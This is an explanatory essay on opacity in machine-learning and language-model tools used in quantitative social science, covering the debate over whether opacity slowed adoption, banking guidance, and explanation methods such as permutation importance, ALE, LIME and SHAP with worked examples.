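# The black-box problem in AI-assisted quantitative analysis, and whether explanation methods can justify trust in its results

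## What makes a quantitative analysis a black box

A black box is a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Economists, sociologists, political scientists, epidemiologists and ecologists now use many such systems. These systems include machine-learning models, which a computer fits to data with few instructions about the form the answer should take, including large language models, which are trained on text. The black-box problem is that a researcher who must defend a result to colleagues or referees cannot show them how the system reached it.

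In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, the statistician Bradley Efron (2020) used data on 812 very sick newborn babies at an African facility, 207 of whom died. He first ran a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features (input variables, here eleven of them, such as gestational age and body weight) into a probability of death. Gestational age had a coefficient of −0.474 with a standard error of 0.163. This means that if two babies are alike on the other ten features and one is a standard deviation higher in gestational age, that baby's estimated odds of dying are about 38 per cent lower. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, implies a reduction of roughly 14 to 55 per cent. A critic can object that gestational age and body weight are too closely related to separate, or that the relationship is not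 a straight line, and each objection concerns a particular number that a different analysis might change.

Efron then fitted a random forest of 501 decision trees to the same records. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no splits grown on a random resample of the babies, and the trees vote on whether a baby will live or die. On babies left out of the fitting, the forest was wrong 17 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the regression. But the forest has no single coefficient for gestational age, and so no standard error for one, because that feature enters many trees at many cut-off points and its effect in each depends on the splits above it. The same is true of neural networks and of boosted trees, which are small trees added one after another to correct the errors of those before.

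### Training and testing

Survey data suit both kinds of analysis. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the value of American homes from 150 variables in a national housing survey, using ordinary regression and a random forest, among other methods. For each method, the computer received data on homes with known values and a loss function, a formula that measures how far a prediction is from the true value. Training is the search for a rule with a low total loss. A tree-growing program tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the split that separates the cases best, and repeats the search within each resulting group. A program that trains a neural network starts with arbitrary weights, computes predictions, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats these steps many times.

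A flexible enough rule can simply memorise its examples. A tree can keep splitting until every house sits in a leaf of its own, and it will then fit the training data perfectly and new houses badly. This is overfitting, and researchers guard against it by keeping some data out of training and using them only for the test. Mullainathan and Spiess trained on 10,000 homes and tested on 41,808 others. Their score was R², which for held-out data is commonly computed as

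R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average value in the training data. A score of 1 means perfect prediction; 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone. On its own training data the random forest scored 85.1 per cent, and on the held-out homes 45.5 per cent. The regression went from 47.3 to 41.7 per cent. The forest was still ahead, but by far less than the training scores suggested.

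Trying many models can also inflate the reported score. If a researcher picks the best of a thousand models by test score and then reports that score, part of it is luck. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the data into three sets, one for training, one for choosing among models and one for the final test.

### Why the fitted parameters have no separate meaning

Unlike a regression coefficient, a weight in a neural network usually does not belong to a named feature. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a fixed curve. Beyond the first layer, a weight multiplies a blend of all the features, and the other weights determine that blend. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same. *How Complexity Contributes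 to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) stresses that starting the training from different weights can also lead to a different end point. Models typically have millions of weights and the largest have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024), so nobody could go through them one by one even if each had a meaning.

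Random forests have fewer parts, but those parts are hardly more informative. Efron's second example used the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of them with prostate cancer. A forest trained on 51 of the men misclassified only one of the other 51. It used 348 of the genes, which the software ranked by their importance to the forest. Efron removed the top-ranked gene and trained a new forest, which made no errors. A forest trained without any of the 348 genes also made none. Many genes are weakly associated with the disease, and the algorithm can combine them in many different ways to predict it. A biologist therefore could not treat the ranking as a list of the genes that matter, because accurate prediction required none of the 348.

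### Four jobs for AI in quantitative research

The most familiar task is predicting an outcome. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used what American families reported between a child's birth and age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The models could draw on more than 15,000 features, so a researcher cannot easily see which combination produced the forecast for a given family. The predictions were weak, with a median R² of 0.03 and a median gain of 0.01 over a regression on a single feature. These figures come from half the sample and from standard methods, so newer methods may do better. They agree with the results of an earlier competition on the same survey, where Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2018), in *Winning Models for GPA,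 Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*, reported that their winning predictions were at most 20 per cent better than guessing the average.

Researchers also use AI to measure variables. Mullainathan and Spiess mention using satellite images to measure economic activity and company filings to sort firms into industries. Language models can code speeches, news stories or interview answers. Suppose a political scientist has a model mark 50,000 speeches as populist or not, then compares the parties by regression. Anyone can read the regression and the instructions given to the model, but nobody can read the rule the model actually applied to each speech. If it marks one party's speeches as populist too readily, the error will look like a real difference between the parties, and with 50,000 speeches the standard error will be small enough to make the estimate look precise.

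Machine-learning models are also used, less visibly, within causal analysis to estimate quantities needed only to make a comparison fair. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens, in the Journal of Economic Perspectives (2017), use the minimum wage as an example. States with a high cost of living may choose higher minimum wages, so the raw difference in employment between states with high and low minimum wages is not the effect of the policy. To correct for this, a researcher might use a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each state was to set a high minimum wage, given its other characteristics. The published result is still one effect with one standard error, like the coefficient for gestational age, but the reader cannot tell how the opaque model behind it weighed the differences between states.

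Finally, AI can be the analyst. A language-model agent cleans the data, chooses a method, runs the code and writes up the conclusion. The arithmetic may be entirely open, since anyone with the code can rerun it, and the final model may be a plain regression. But readers can't see why the agent dropped certain cases, or how many other versions it tried before it settled on the one it reported. Human analysts often leave out this information too.

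### Sources of opacity

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical skill, and scale and complexity. Philosophers of science still use her list, as in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026).

Secrecy is common in research tools. University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* describes wildlife trackers that deliver processed locations but withhold the raw data, and survey companies that disclose little about how they select respondents. A secret system may be quite simple. One proprietary program that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending appears simple from its documentation, and its owner could end the opacity by publishing the program. Opacity that comes from a lack of skill can also be fixed, through training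 or help from a colleague who knows the method.

Opacity caused by complexity is harder to remove, because it remains even for experts with full access. The usually cited definition comes from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything relevant to whether to accept its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, by their nature, could never know all of it. Boge and Paul Grünke have added a third level, for processes that nobody could know completely. A trade secret makes a model opaque only in the first and weakest of these senses.

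Whether an analysis is a black box depends largely on what counts as relevant to its result. Few people would call a large regression a black box, even though nobody checks its arithmetic by hand, because its users know what the program is computing and what each coefficient stands for. By contrast, Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps to an output while the output is being produced. Stein and Raidl add that the training is opaque too, because engineers can record every change in every weight and still not understand why training took the course it did.

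### Interpretable models and explanation methods

Researchers who want to see how a model reaches its predictions have two kinds of tool, which are easy to confuse. One is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read how it turns inputs into a prediction. Efron built one for the newborn babies, a single decision tree with eight end points. A doctor can take a baby's measurements, follow the splits and arrive at a group, such as one of 412 babies of whom 5 per cent died. The tree was wrong about 18 per cent of the time in cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions of the data), compared with 17 per cent for the forest. However, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, warn that single trees often predict rather poorly and can change a good deal from one sample to the next, which is why researchers combine them into forests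 that nobody can read.

An explanation method describes a black-box model after training, without changing it. Most of the popular methods approximate the model from a record of its inputs and outputs, according to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). Some methods work only for certain models, such as neural networks. Others work for any model, including LIME, a widely used method that identifies the parts of an input that most influence a given output. A doctor who reads a decision tree is reading the model that makes the prediction, but an explanation of a random forest is separate from the forest and may match it well or badly. How well an explanation matches the model is called faithfulness.

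### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Understanding how a model works does not establish that its output is right. The one-feature regressions that Cantrell and colleagues used for comparison are as readable as a model can be, yet most of them predicted almost nothing. A model can also be accurate without being understood. AlphaFold 2, a neural network, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that comparisons with data indicate high accuracy for a large share of these predictions, while computer scientists still struggle to explain why AI systems produce the outputs they do.

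The third question is whether a researcher is justified in relying on the output. Someone who copies a figure from a chatbot without checking it may have the right figure but still not be justified in publishing it. Even good grounds for relying on a result can cover fewer cases than expected. Efron's random forest for prostate cancer had an error rate of 2 per cent when he divided the men at random into training and test groups. When he trained it on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, the rate was 24 per cent. He suspects that the study enrolled the men roughly in that order and that its methods changed slightly over time. The random test was valid, but it justified relying on the forest only for men measured under the same conditions.

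There are two broad ways to become entitled to believe an output. One is to inspect the model, the code or an explanation and judge whether the output rests on good grounds. The other is to rely on a track record, a history of outputs compared with known answers. Beisbart suggests, for example, that AlphaFold 2's past success justifies belief in its next prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether a track record can be enough by itself.

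The routes are not equally available for all four jobs. People can eventually compare a forecast with the outcome, and they can code a sample of speeches by hand to see how often the model agrees with them. They cannot check an estimate of a causal effect this way, because nobody observes what employment in a state would have been under a different minimum wage. Mullainathan and Spiess likewise distinguish prediction, whose quality anyone can measure, from parameter estimation, which typically requires assumptions about the process that produced the data.

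## How far opacity slowed the use of machine learning in research

Many social scientists have been slow to adopt machine learning. A common explanation is that they could not see how the models reached their results, which is plausible because researchers have to defend their estimates in ways that a company forecasting its sales does not. But the evidence for this explanation is largely researchers' impressions of why their colleagues hesitate, and surveys and publication counts support other explanations at least as strongly.

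### What a published estimate needs

Suppose an economist wants to know how schooling affects earnings. She first has to name her estimand, the exact quantity she is trying to estimate. It might be the average change in yearly earnings if every adult in a country had spent one more year at school. She also has to state how uncertain her estimate is, explain how it bears on a theory of why schooling raises earnings, and persuade referees that nothing other than schooling accounts for it.

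A regression table suits an economist studying the effect of schooling on income, because the coefficient on schooling may estimate that effect and comes with a standard error. A random forest trained on the same data gives only a predicted income for each person, so the economist has to do more work to estimate the effect from those predictions.

Some of that work is simple, as Lundberg, Brand and Jeon (2022), in *Researcher reasoning meets computational capacity*, point out. The economist uses the forest to predict everyone's earnings, adds one year to everyone's schooling, predicts again and averages the differences:

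average effect = (1/n) Σ [f(sᵢ + 1, zᵢ) − f(sᵢ, zᵢ)]

Here n is the number of people, f is the trained model, sᵢ is person i's years of schooling and zᵢ stands for that person's other features. For a regression that adds up weighted features, the formula gives the coefficient on schooling. With either model, the result is a causal effect only under further assumptions, mainly that people with more schooling do not differ from others in some unmeasured way that also affects earnings. A readable coefficient does not make that assumption true, and Lundberg and colleagues think social scientists' comfort with coefficients is often misplaced.

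The formula does not give a valid standard error, which is one reason statisticians developed double machine learning. It also does not show a referee how the forest adjusted for other features, such as family income. So opacity can make an estimate harder to defend even when it does not stop a researcher from producing one.

### The two cultures of statistics

Statisticians were arguing about opaque models long before language models existed. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. Members of the first, to which he assigned 98 per cent of statisticians, assume a formula for how inputs produce outcomes, with some random noise, and estimate its parameters from the data. Members of the second treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any rule that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman belonged to the second, and had spent thirteen years as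 a consultant on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles.

Breiman also made an early version of the claim that opacity slows adoption. His friends in biostatistics told him, "Doctors can interpret logistic regression." He agreed that doctors could not interpret fifty trees hooked together, and he expected them to give up accuracy for a model they could read. His evidence came from conversation, though he also observed that logistic regression had become the standard for publication in medical journals.

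Breiman thought the doctors were making a mistake, because conclusions drawn from a fitted formula are about the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the formula fits badly. His example was a set of records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 features. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6 per cent, logistic regression 17.4 per cent and a random forest 12.3 per cent. Judged by the size of their standardised coefficients, the two most important features in the regression were 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. In the forest, the most important features were 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone was wrong only 14.3 per cent of the time.

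A doctor could have read the regression correctly and still misjudged which measurements predict death. But this is one small dataset, and a feature that predicts death may not cause it. Efron's prostate data give another reason to be cautious about a random forest's ranking of features.

The British statistician David Cox replied in the same issue. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the better choice when the new cases resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But researchers often want to know what would happen under different conditions, such as how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. Held-out data cannot test such a prediction, because nobody has made the change.

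Cox also listed what he wanted from a statistical model. It should connect with background knowledge and earlier work, and give some indication of the process that produced the data. Its main parameters should each have a clear meaning in the subject, and it should describe random variation well enough for researchers to judge the precision of their estimates. It should also fit the data adequately, though Cox did not treat fit as the main reason to choose one model over another. A random forest chosen for its accuracy fits the data adequately but may meet none of the other requirements.

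Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, used a standard formula to show why the two aims lead to different models. When a researcher predicts an outcome Y for a new case with features x, the expected squared error has three parts:

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

A model's prediction error has three parts. One is variation in the outcome that no model using the same features can remove. Another is bias, the error from giving the model the wrong form, and the third is variance, the error from having only a sample to fit it to. Researchers who want to explain an outcome try to make the bias small so that the model matches the theory, while those who want to predict it minimise the total error and may accept some bias to reduce the variance. A model that leaves out a real but weak cause can therefore predict better than the correct model, because estimating that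 cause's effect from a small sample would add more error than it removes.

Mullainathan and Spiess brought the distinction to economics and concluded that economists would have to look for tasks that suit machine learning. On this account, an economist might have no use for a random forest even if she could follow every decision tree in it.

Shmueli also reported that she and Otto Koppius had examined 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in the two leading journals of information systems, a field whose researchers usually have training in economics or the behavioural sciences. Only 52 of the empirical papers made predictive claims, and only seven of those built or tested a predictive model properly. Opacity cannot explain much of this, since anyone can test a plain regression on held-out data. Shmueli suggested that prediction was rare because researchers in these fields learned little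 about it from their statistics textbooks and many considered it unscientific.

### Publication counts and surveys

Machine learning has since become more common in social science. In *The rise of machine learning in the academic social sciences*, Rahal, Verhagen and Kirk (2022) found terms connected with it in 0.63 per cent of social science abstracts from 1960 to 2017 and in 2.34 per cent of those published since. The first figure averages over decades when few of the methods existed, and both include papers that only discuss machine learning. They attribute the slow start to a preference for simple explanations and estimated coefficients over predictions, a lack of graduate training, small datasets and limited computing power. They treat explanation methods as a reason for optimism but do not list opacity as a separate obstacle.

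Evidence from single disciplines is similar. De Slegte, Spruyt and Van Droogenbroeck, in *The Use of Machine Learning Methods in Political Science*, attribute a decade of growth in the field's use of these methods to the increasing volume and variety of data. *Artificial Intelligence in the Field of Economics* (2022) found that economists at higher-quality institutions engage more with AI. A model is equally opaque at every institution, so better access to training, data and computing seems a more plausible explanation, although a correlation cannot establish it.

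A survey of American social scientists comes closer to testing the claim. In *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research*, Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent half of the recipients questions about "machine learning" and the other half the same questions about "AI". Most of the people they later interviewed took "AI" to mean language models such as ChatGPT. Of those asked about machine learning, 52 per cent reported high or very high acceptance of it in their field, against 36 per cent of those asked about AI. Participants said they trusted machine learning more partly because it was more transparent. Yet 40 per cent of those asked about machine learning had never used it in their research, against 27 per cent for AI. Machine learning was also less familiar, with 49 per cent knowing its core concepts slightly or not at all, against 26 per cent for AI.

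If opacity were the main obstacle for these researchers, they should have used the more opaque tools less, though the comparison is imperfect because they used the tools for different jobs. A sociologist who asks ChatGPT to find a bug in her code can run the code to see whether it works, so she has less need to know how ChatGPT reached its answer. Some respondents did complain about the opacity of statistical models, and one called the difficulty of interpretation "probably the biggest challenge". The sample was also small and may be unrepresentative, since only 284 of about 8,000 people invited gave usable answers.

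*Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"* (Research Information, 2025) reports on surveys of researchers in all disciplines by the publisher Wiley. The share using AI tools rose from 57 per cent in 2024 to 84 per cent in 2025, while the share worried about inaccuracies rose from 51 to 64 per cent, which shows that worry about a tool can grow at the same time as its use. In the 2025 survey, 57 per cent named a lack of guidelines and training as a primary barrier to using AI more. The figures cover AI tools in general, and 80 per cent of the researchers used mainstream ones such as ChatGPT, so they are little evidence of whether an economist would replace a regression with a neural network.

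Researchers who say directly that opacity held their colleagues back tend not to measure the effect. Lundberg and colleagues list worry about black boxes as one source of hesitation, along with the time it takes to learn new methods and the belief that theory should lead social science. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, state more definitely that researchers long avoided using machine-learning predictions to identify causes because the models' inner workings were so complex. But a regression does not identify causes just because people can read it. Liu and Yu also found that researchers studying crime, markets and households had already begun to use explanation methods, while those in public administration had not. A remedy for opacity was available, but it had not been enough to bring machine learning into public administration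 research, although researchers there may have needed more time to learn it.

In ecology, critics complain that opacity has not slowed adoption enough. Ivan Jarić and colleagues warned in 2026 that ecologists increasingly depend on tools they cannot inspect. The University of Exeter's summary lists pressure to publish, growing datasets and the urgency of environmental crises among the causes. Jarić and colleagues recommend using open-source tools where possible, testing proprietary tools against transparent datasets, and carefully recording versions and settings. They also suggest comparing the results of several methods, which researchers can do without inspecting any of them.

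The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had made a similar diagnosis two years earlier. In *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), it warned that researchers cannot always explain the outputs of complex models and that a growing number of studies using machine learning cannot be reproduced. Peter Dayan, a member of the group that wrote the underlying report, said that cost, availability and skills can limit the adoption of new scientific methods, but did not mention opacity.

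### Other reasons for slow uptake

In many social science problems, researchers would gain little accuracy by giving up a readable model. Machine learning was only slightly more accurate than regression in Mullainathan and Spiess's study of house values and in Cantrell and colleagues' study of family outcomes.

Economists have a way to measure how much room for improvement a theory leaves. Annie Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a score called completeness:

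completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the economic model) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error)

Suppose a naive rule has an error of 100, an economic model has an error of 62 and the best possible prediction from the same inputs has an error of 60. The economic model achieves 38 of the 40 points of possible improvement, so its completeness is 95 per cent and even a perfect algorithm could add very little. Researchers often estimate the lowest achievable error with a flexible machine-learning model. In several studies they found existing theories nearly complete, such as those predicting how much people value a simple lottery or how often players cooperate in repeated games. These are mostly laboratory problems with few inputs. Liang also cites work in which machine learning outperformed classic models, including in predicting people's future jobs and wages.

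Machine learning has also had mixed results in macroeconomic forecasting. Pereira (2025), in *Predictive economics*, concludes that it brings modest gains in stable conditions, where simpler methods do well enough, and larger gains when relationships are strongly nonlinear. During disruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic, it could adapt faster because forecasters could retrain it.

Newer methods of text analysis do not always perform better either. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) revisited a study that had used an older, easier-to-interpret method to predict facts about applicants from 238,892 college admissions essays. Newer and more opaque methods did not do meaningfully better. Alvero and colleagues worry that sociologists now feel pressure to use whatever computer scientists consider most advanced, and that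 authors who choose older methods may be penalised. Their concern is the opposite of Breiman's complaint about medical journals. Neither Breiman nor Alvero and colleagues counted referees' decisions, so the effect of peer review remains uncertain.

Of 31 leading American sociology programmes, 21 offered graduate teaching in computational methods, but only ten offered a course specifically on computational text analysis. A sociologist without this training may call a method a black box when a course would have taught them how it works. Burrell traced this kind of opacity to a lack of skill.

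Small samples are a further obstacle, because a flexible model fitted to a few hundred cases can have high variance, the third term in Shmueli's formula. This is only a tendency, since Breiman's random forest did well with 155 patients.

Many questions in social science are also causal. Liang points out that a model of what drives economic development is worth more to a government than one that only forecasts which countries will escape poverty, because the government can act on the causes. Pereira adds the economist Robert Lucas's older warning that a model that has learned only past patterns may fail once a new policy changes how people behave.

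These causes probably reinforce one another. A researcher who gives up a coefficient and its standard error gets very little in return if accuracy improves by one point and her question is causal anyway. When the gain is large, as in coding millions of social media posts that no team could read, researchers seem willing to accept an opaque model. Opacity may therefore have slowed adoption mainly where machine learning would have added little.

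### Explanation requirements in banking

The most direct measurement of opacity as an obstacle comes from finance, although it surveyed firms, not researchers. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 118 firms what limited their use of AI, apart from regulation. The firms ranked the safety and robustness of the models first and the need for appropriate transparency and explainability third. Transparency and explainability were a large constraint for 16 per cent of firms and a medium one for 38 per cent, compared with 25 and 32 per cent for a shortage of skills. Meanwhile, the share of firms using AI had risen from 58 per cent in 2022 to 75 per cent.

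The firms often adopted systems they did not fully understand. Of those using or planning to use AI, 46 per cent reported only a "partial understanding" of the technology, while 34 per cent reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributes this largely to the use of models bought from other companies. Firms may not have access to the details of models they did not build. Among firms already using AI, 81 per cent applied some explanation method. The most popular were rankings of features by importance and Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features.

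In 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance to banks, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance, meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, advises them to check whether a model's design is sound and then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Checking the design may mean evaluating the theory behind it, but the agencies write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models.

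A bank that predicts loan defaults with boosted trees could therefore support the design by comparing the trees with a logistic regression, then check the predictions against actual defaults. Under this guidance, an explanation method is one of several possible kinds of evidence. The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, but they can still act against a bank if its poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

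The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance, SR 26-2, because these systems are new and changing quickly. A bank's analysts can use the guidance to assess a random forest, but if they give the same data to a language-model agent, they have to rely on the bank's own rules to decide what checks its work needs.

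## How explanation methods describe a model's predictions

An explanation method is a kind of experiment in which a researcher alters the inputs to a trained model, records how its predictions change, and summarises the changes as a number, a curve or a sentence. Most of the methods below work on any model the researcher can run, even if she has never seen its code.

Explanations can be local or global. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) describe a local interpretation as covering which parts of a single case affect its prediction, and a global one as covering which features matter in general. A bank that has to tell a customer why it refused a loan needs a local explanation. A sociologist writing about income across a country usually needs a global one, but several popular methods explain one case at a time, so she has to combine the results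 herself.

### Permutation importance

Suppose a model predicts yearly income from schooling, work experience and region. To find out how much its accuracy depends on schooling, a researcher can shuffle the schooling column, so that each person gets somebody else's years of schooling, and run the model again without retraining it. The column still contains the same values, but they are no longer related to people's incomes. If the predictions get much worse, the model was relying on schooling.

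Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, who trace the measure to Breiman's work on random forests, express it as a ratio:

importance = (average loss with the feature shuffled) / (average loss with the original data)

If the income model has a mean squared error of 100, and shuffling schooling raises it to 180, the importance of schooling is 180/100, or 1.8. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature for its accuracy. The value can fall below 1 if the model has a relationship backwards, for example if it predicts higher incomes for a group that earns less. The calculation requires the true outcomes as well as the model. Researchers usually repeat the shuffle several times because a single shuffle can be unrepresentative.

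Permutation importance describes one fitted model. A feature can be important to that model even though another model could predict equally well without it. Efron's forest, for example, predicted equally well when it was retrained without the top-ranked gene.

The ratio also does not show how the prediction changes with the variable. From a value of 1.8 for schooling, a reader cannot tell whether the model predicts higher or lower incomes for people with more schooling, or whether the twelfth year affects the prediction more than the sixteenth.

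### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot shows direction and shape. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001, and it became the most popular way of plotting what a black-box model does with a feature. The researcher sets everyone's schooling to, say, ten years, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. She then repeats this for eleven years, twelve years and so on, and joins the averages into a curve:

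PD(s) = (1/n) Σ f(s, zᵢ)

Here f is the model, s is the chosen number of years and zᵢ is person i's other features. This is similar to the earlier calculation of the average effect of one more year of schooling, except that it sets everyone's schooling to the same number of years instead of adding one year to each person's.

Setting everyone's schooling to the same value can create people unlike any in the data, such as a nineteen-year-old with a doctorate, and the model's predictions for them may be wild guesses. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid this. The researcher divides the range of schooling into short intervals. For the people in each interval, she computes the model's prediction with schooling at the top of the interval, subtracts the prediction with schooling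 at the bottom, and averages the differences. She then adds up the averages from left to right:

ALE(s) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(bₖ, zᵢ) − f(bₖ₋₁, zᵢ)] − constant

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains s. The second runs over the nₖ people in interval k, which extends from bₖ₋₁ to bₖ. Suppose the average differences, in thousands, are 3 between ten and twelve years of schooling, 2 between twelve and fourteen, and 6 between fourteen and sixteen. The curve starts at 0 and climbs to 3, 5 and then 11. Subtracting the constant shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero, so only differences in height matter.

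ALE changes each person's schooling only to the edges of their own interval, so the model mostly predicts for realistic people. ALE also needs fewer predictions. A partial dependence curve with 50 points requires 50 predictions for each person in the data, while an ALE curve requires two, however many intervals the researcher chooses.

Both plots show averages, which can hide differences between people. If the model predicts that longer hours raise pay for younger people and lower it for older people, the average curve may be flat. A researcher can look for such patterns by plotting two features together.

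### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) describes a single prediction. A complicated model may behave irregularly across the whole dataset but almost linearly near one case, so LIME approximates the complicated model there with a simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tried it on text and images.

For a text, the procedure starts by listing the words that appear in it. The program makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the black-box model on every copy. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The regression minimises

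Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of words it still contains, f is the black-box model and g is the regression. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The researcher also limits the number of words the regression may use, perhaps to ten, so that a person can read the result. The output is a short list of words, each with a positive or negative coefficient.

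Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that classified messages from internet discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. But for one message, the words with the most influence on its prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of the message headers, and the problem could not be detected from held-out accuracy because the held-out messages had the same quirk.

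A political scientist whose model marks speeches as populist could run the same check. If the explanations keep listing a party's name, she has reason to suspect the model is recognising the party rather than the rhetoric, and she can remove the name and test again. Each explanation covers only one speech, so she would need to look at many explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure that picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features.

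LIME can fail if the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, because no straight line will then fit it well. LIME can measure the fit on its altered copies and report it. The explanation also depends on which parts of the input LIME can delete. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, blanking out patches of the image cannot reveal the reason, because the tint is in every patch. LIME also generates the copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as one source of uncertainty in LIME's results.

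### Shapley values and SHAP

Economists may know Shapley values from game theory, where they divide a shared gain among the people who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the owner knows what the profit would be for every possible group, she can pay each employee the average amount profit rises when that person joins. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds a general explanation method, SHAP, on this idea, with features in place of employees and the prediction in place of profit.

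The calculation needs a prediction for every subset of features, but most models cannot run with a feature missing. The usual solution is to keep the person's own values for the features in the subset, fill in the rest from other people in the data, and average the resulting predictions. The function v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known.

For example, a model might use a woman's schooling and experience to predict that her income is 50,000. If neither feature is known, her expected income is 30,000, the average for everyone. It is 40,000 if only her schooling is known and 34,000 if only her experience is known. The prediction is 20,000 above the average, and the explanation has to divide that difference between the two features.

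If schooling comes first, it raises the expected income from 30 to 40, a gain of 10, and experience then adds another 10. If experience comes first, it adds 4, from 30 to 34, and schooling then adds 16. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

schooling = (10 + 16) / 2 = 13

experience = (4 + 10) / 2 = 7

The two values add up to 20. For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

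where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, that share is one half for each set, which gives the two averages above.

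In the example, schooling alone adds 10 and experience alone adds 4. The remaining 6 appears only when both are known, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each feature. A reader who sees only the resulting 13 and 7 cannot tell that the features interact in the model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) therefore presents a version that reports the interaction separately, which here would give 10 for schooling, 4 for experience and 6 for the combination.

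A full SHAP analysis gives every prediction a list of this kind. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical list for a forecast of a household's electricity use, with +0.23 for last week's use, −0.15 for the time of year and +0.08 for holidays. High use last week raised the forecast, and the time of year lowered it.

### The axioms behind the Shapley value

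Plenty of other rules would also divide the 20 without remainder. The case for Shapley's rule is that it is the only one with four properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the value with all features known and the value with none.
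- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set they could join receive equal shares.
- Null player: a feature that never makes any difference receives zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Crediting the features in one fixed order, with schooling always first, would satisfy every property except symmetry, because two interchangeable features could receive different shares depending on their place in the order. Linearity helps with random forests, because a program can explain each tree separately and average the results.

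Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a slightly different set of properties. The most important is consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's share must not fall.

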